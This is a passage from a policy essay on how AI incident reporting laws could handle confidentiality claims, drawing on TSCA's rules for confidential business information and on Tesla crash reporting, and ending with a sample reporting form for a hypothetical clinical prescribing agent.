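EPA's backlog is the best argument against relying on review. Between October 2024 and April 2025, total cases grew by 1,948 but final decisions by only 464, based on EPA's earlier figures. Under TSCA, a claim stands if EPA misses its deadline. Automatically publishing the text instead would punish the company for the authority's delay. However, California and New York set such high thresholds for AI incidents that an official could probably read every report. Sampling would be more useful in the European Union, where harm to one person can be enough to require a report.

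### Expiry dates

Most confidentiality claims under TSCA last ten years. A company that wants longer must apply at least 30 days before the claim expires, and EPA can grant any number of ten-year extensions. If the information no longer matters, the claim can lapse without anyone having to prove that the company was wrong to make it.

The first claims reached their limit on 22 June 2026. EPA's first public list contained 294 claims (Marrapese, 2026, *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire*). Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026) reported that the agency expected the process to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. EPA does not appear to have published how many claims have lapsed since June, so we cannot yet judge how much information expiry will release.

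The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) has some gaps that AI legislators could avoid. EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026) confirms that claims for information exempt from substantiation are also exempt from expiry. According to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), a company seeking an extension for anything except a chemical's identity can simply ask EPA to reconsider the reasons the company gave ten years earlier, which may not show whether the information still needs protection.

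Companies worry about losing a real secret by accident, for example because the notice that a claim is expiring went to an employee who had left. EPA contacts companies directly and publishes lists of expiring claims, and it will not release anything if its own notice or review is late. This protects companies well, but a slow agency can keep information hidden long after the ten years are over.

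Ten years of confidentiality is too long for most AI incidents. A confidence score from a retired model is unlikely to help a rival, so a two-year limit with extensions would be more reasonable. The method of an attack could stay hidden until the developer has fixed the weakness and customers have had time to install the fix.

A ban can also end confidentiality protection. If EPA bans a chemical, the law presumes that confidential information about it loses protection, and the company must argue for keeping it secret. A regulator that ordered an AI system off the market could apply the same presumption to incident reports about that system.

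### Penalties for claiming too much

TSCA punishes officials who disclose too much much more harshly than companies that claim too much confidentiality. Someone who knowingly and wilfully releases protected information can go to prison for up to a year. The confidentiality section has no matching penalty for an excessive claim. The Act's general civil penalty, which the Code sets at up to $37,500 per violation, might cover a false certification, but many excessive claims are exaggerations that a company could defend as honest opinions. An official who is unsure about a passage therefore has a strong personal reason to withhold it.

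It would be difficult to fine developers for overclaiming secrecy because the authority would have to prove what the developer believed. Losing the claim would be a simpler penalty. If a developer marked an entire narrative as secret, the authority could return it and allow ten days to mark specific passages. If the developer marked everything again, it would lose the claim.

A clerical mistake could make a real secret public. TSCA gives companies 30 days' notice before most disclosures and lets them sue to prevent one, and an AI law should do the same. The authority should also remove patients' details and live security weaknesses itself, even if the company has filled in the form badly. No regulator appears to have published evidence on how much either kind of penalty reduces excessive claims.

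### Markers, reasons and substitutes

A redaction notice is more useful if it also shows what kind of information was withheld, why, when the redaction expires and whether an official has approved the claim. California's SB 53 already makes developers describe and justify redactions in their published safety frameworks, though not in incident reports.

TSCA also requires a company that hides a chemical's name to supply a generic name that describes the structure as specifically as possible without giving away the secret. EPA then assigns the chemical a permanent identifier and puts it on the non-confidential information it receives about that chemical. Readers can therefore tell that five studies concern the same substance without knowing which one. When the claim ends, EPA links the identifier to the real name.

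An authority could also give each hidden software version a permanent code. Researchers could then see, for example, that one version was involved in 40 crashes and the next in three, although they would still need mileage to compare crash rates. Tesla would probably object, as it did in court, that rivals could compare its versions. But rivals could not learn from the codes what had changed between versions, and the public could use them to investigate whether an update had made the cars safer.

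The system depends on the authority keeping up. When Denison checked, half of the 369 chemicals with hidden names had no identifier.

A detailed reason for a redaction can give away a secret, so companies will tend to write something vague, as EPA did in its own decisions. An authority could instead offer a fixed list of reasons, such as "detection setting", "attack method" or "supplier's data". Readers would learn less about each redaction than from a good explanation, but they could count the reasons and notice if a company had claimed a detection setting in every report it filed.

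### The same rule for all of a firm's incidents

None of these rules would prevent a company from releasing the details that favour it. Tesla announced that the driver in the Katy crash had pressed the accelerator all the way down, but it has not said whether the driver in the Clute crash did the same. A rule of equal treatment would extend such a release to the same field in the company's reports of similar incidents. Once Tesla had published the accelerator's position in one fatal crash, NHTSA would publish it for Tesla's other fatal crashes with driver assistance. The software's settings would stay confidential because Tesla had not released them.

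No incident reporting law appears to contain this rule, but US courts have a similar one for legal privilege. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, a party that deliberately discloses privileged material may also have to disclose other material on the same subject if it would be unfair to consider one without the other.

Companies might respond by publishing nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents that no US law required them to, and a rule that made each disclosure more burdensome could end that. The rule should therefore cover only fields in mandatory reports, and only incidents of the same kind. A company could still answer a false accusation with data from its logs, but readers could then check the same data in cases where nobody had accused it. Some companies that now disclose incidents would probably stop, but I expect that loss to be small where an investigator can publish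 the facts anyway, as the National Transportation Safety Board did for Katy.

### Access without publication

Some people need the full text even if the public doesn't. TSCA requires EPA to give confidential information to a state government that asks in writing and has agreed to protect it. It also lets a doctor or nurse treating someone exposed to a chemical obtain the chemical's identity by explaining the need and signing a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, EPA must disclose the information first, and the explanation and agreement can come later. NHTSA, by contrast, says it can't share redacted crash narratives with the states.

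An AI law could give the same right to a hospital whose patients an AI agent had harmed, and to vetted researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers apply for data held by very large online platforms. A researcher with access to Tesla's redacted narratives could sort thousands of crashes by cause and publish the totals without revealing any engineering details.

Readers couldn't check the text themselves, so they would have to trust those totals. The authority could reduce this problem by admitting several teams, including critics of the industry, and letting them check one another's work. Companies may resist even limited access. In a lawsuit by the Environmental Defense Fund, a court ordered EPA to hand over about 84 complete notices on new chemicals under a protective order. According to Steptoe, EPA missed the deadline of 23 March 2026, and the chemical company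 Arkema sued to keep its information out of the handover, arguing that the protective order was inadequate.

The authority can also write its own public summary of each incident. This removes the company's control over the wording, and an official who has read the full report can omit a secret while still explaining the cause. The drawbacks are that writing summaries takes work and that the official may misunderstand the technology or be too gentle with the company. Letting the company correct factual errors, and publishing its corrections, would help with misunderstandings. With only a few serious incidents a year, the work should be manageable. Annual totals of the kind California plans would be much less informative than these summaries.

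In European aviation, Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary incident reporting with protections for the people who report. It requires the removal of identifying details and promotes a "just culture", in which people aren't punished for honest mistakes but remain responsible for gross negligence and deliberate violations. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites the regulation as evidence that a duty to report is compatible with lenient treatment of the reporter, but gives no figures on how much it has increased reporting.

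Anonymity would suit Corvane's engineers, who might otherwise hide that they had switched off the dose check. Encouraging that kind of disclosure is a weaker reason to hide Corvane's name. Without company names, nobody outside the authority could tell whether ten similar failures came from ten developers or one. An AI law could remove the names of staff and patients but keep the firm's name.

### Categories in place of narratives

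Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, go further and suggest that standardised public reports on AI agents compromised by attackers avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain enough reports. Their main reason is privacy, since free text can contain personal data or confidential details that nobody notices before publication. They also want developers to keep very detailed records, including the agent's memory and tool use. The detail of a report would depend on whether it is for the public, for reproducing the incident or for a court.

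Researchers can count categories without interpreting each company's prose, and a company can't use them to tell a flattering story. Narratives also leave things out, as Jang found with the police in ADS crash reports.

But broad categories can hide the cause of a crash, as they did in those of Tesla's 17 robotaxi reports where a remote operator was driving. A field for who was driving can catch that problem, but no form can have fields for causes nobody has thought of yet. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification of AI methods designed before transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

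The proposal is harder to apply when there are few reports. Suppose an authority receives 40 reports a year and publishes a combination of categories only if at least five reports share it. It could publish at most eight combinations, the number of possible answers to three yes-or-no questions. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that rare combinations may either identify someone or disappear from the published data. These rare combinations are often the new failures that other developers most need to hear about.

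Totals can also reveal confidential information. If an authority reported five incidents involving prescription agents, and a competitor had filed four of them, the competitor could subtract its own reports and learn about the fifth. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could file carefully designed reports for this purpose.

For most incidents, it is better to publish categories with a short narrative and withhold the logs and personal details. If an attack still works, publishing only the categories may be right until the developer has fixed the weakness. Sidhu and colleagues list the balance between structured fields and free text as an open problem, and caution that open-ended questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative answers. An authority could test whether the narratives help by giving analysts the same incidents with and without them and comparing how often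 they identify the cause that a full investigation later finds.

### Fewer reports, more lawsuits and repeated attacks

Companies might report less if they expected publication. Agarwal and Nene write in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) that telecoms operators are often reluctant to disclose AI failures because the information is commercially sensitive and could damage their reputations. Agarwal and Nene recommend mandatory reporting with anonymised data. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where fear of exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting.

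A legal duty to report limits this effect but can't remove it, because a company can avoid some reports by not looking for incidents. The authority therefore needs other sources. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. If customers and employees can report directly to the authority, it can compare their reports with the company's and investigate incidents the company left out.

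Published reports would also help injured people sue. Even if a law barred the reports from evidence, as the 2022 cyber reporting law does, lawyers could still use them as leads. Some companies would therefore write more cautiously, which is a real drawback. But trade secret law does not exist to stop people injured by a company's product from finding evidence.

The best reason for secrecy is the danger that someone will repeat an attack, but this usually justifies withholding only the exact method, such as the hidden instructions to Corvane's agent. Pustozerova and colleagues add a less obvious risk, that someone might attack a company to force it to file a report containing its secrets. They therefore distinguish the evidence a company must preserve from the information it must disclose. The developer can keep complete logs for investigators while the public report names only the type of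 attack.

### A worked form for an AI incident

The form below adapts the template proposed by Sidhu and colleagues, adding a field for corrective action and a confidentiality mark for each entry. The marks have these meanings:

- **Public:** the authority publishes the entry on receipt, and the company can't claim it.
- **Delayed:** the authority publishes it automatically on a set date or after a set event.
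- **Restricted:** only the authority, affected parties and vetted researchers can read it, as far as each needs to.
- **Claimable:** the company may ask to withhold specific words, with reasons, for two years at a time.

Corvane's entries concern the prescription agent that confused pounds with kilograms.

| Field | Corvane's entry | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release 4.2 of the agent, and the name of the underlying model | Public | Clinics need to know whether they are using it, and researchers need to compare versions |
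| Deployment setting | Repeat prescriptions at outpatient clinics | Public | Every customer can already see this |
| Names of the clinics | Three clinics | Restricted | The names could help identify patients |
| Safeguards active | Dose check switched off, activity logging on | Public | Whether a safeguard was on matters to customers and gives a rival little |
| Safeguard settings | The confidence score for approval without a pharmacist | Claimable | Corvane found the score through months of testing |
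| Harm | Eleven excessive doses, one hospital admission | Public | This is the reason for the report |
| Patients' details | Ages, conditions and medicines | Restricted | They are private medical information |
| Cause | The update removed the unit from the weight field | Delayed for up to 60 days | Corvane's first explanation may be wrong |
| Narrative | What the agent did, in order | Claimable by passage, otherwise public | Most of it describes events, not technology |
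| Method of attack, if any | None | Delayed until the fix is in place | Publication could help someone repeat an attack |
| Corrective action | Update withdrawn, dose check restored | Public | Other clinics may need to act |

The narrative and the cause are separate because Sidhu and colleagues' template asks reporters to describe the system's observable behaviour without explaining it. Corvane can report immediately that the agent misread the weights, even if it doesn't yet know why. The public narrative might read:

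> After the update to release 4.2, the agent read body weights in pounds as kilograms and calculated doses more than twice as high as intended. It approved repeat prescriptions for eleven patients without a pharmacist's review, because its confidence was above [one number withheld: safeguard setting; competitive harm claimed; not yet reviewed; expires in two years]. Engineers had switched off the dose check to shorten waiting times.

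Corvane can't claim the last sentence as confidential, because it is embarrassing but not commercially sensitive. The authority would also need the power to override any confidentiality mark in an emergency. TSCA requires EPA to disclose confidential information when necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk, without weighing the cost to the company.

Making the version public is the most debatable choice, because a US judge accepted that Tesla's versions were confidential. A permanent code in its place would be a reasonable compromise for researchers, but a clinic couldn't tell from it whether to stop using the agent.

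Sidhu and colleagues' template also asks reporters to mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and it links the first report to later ones through a shared identifier. Both features would let Corvane file quickly and correct its report later without creating a second incident in the database. It is unsettled whether one fault that harms eleven patients is one incident or eleven. The form could record both numbers to avoid repeating the mistake of counting 156 device failures as one.
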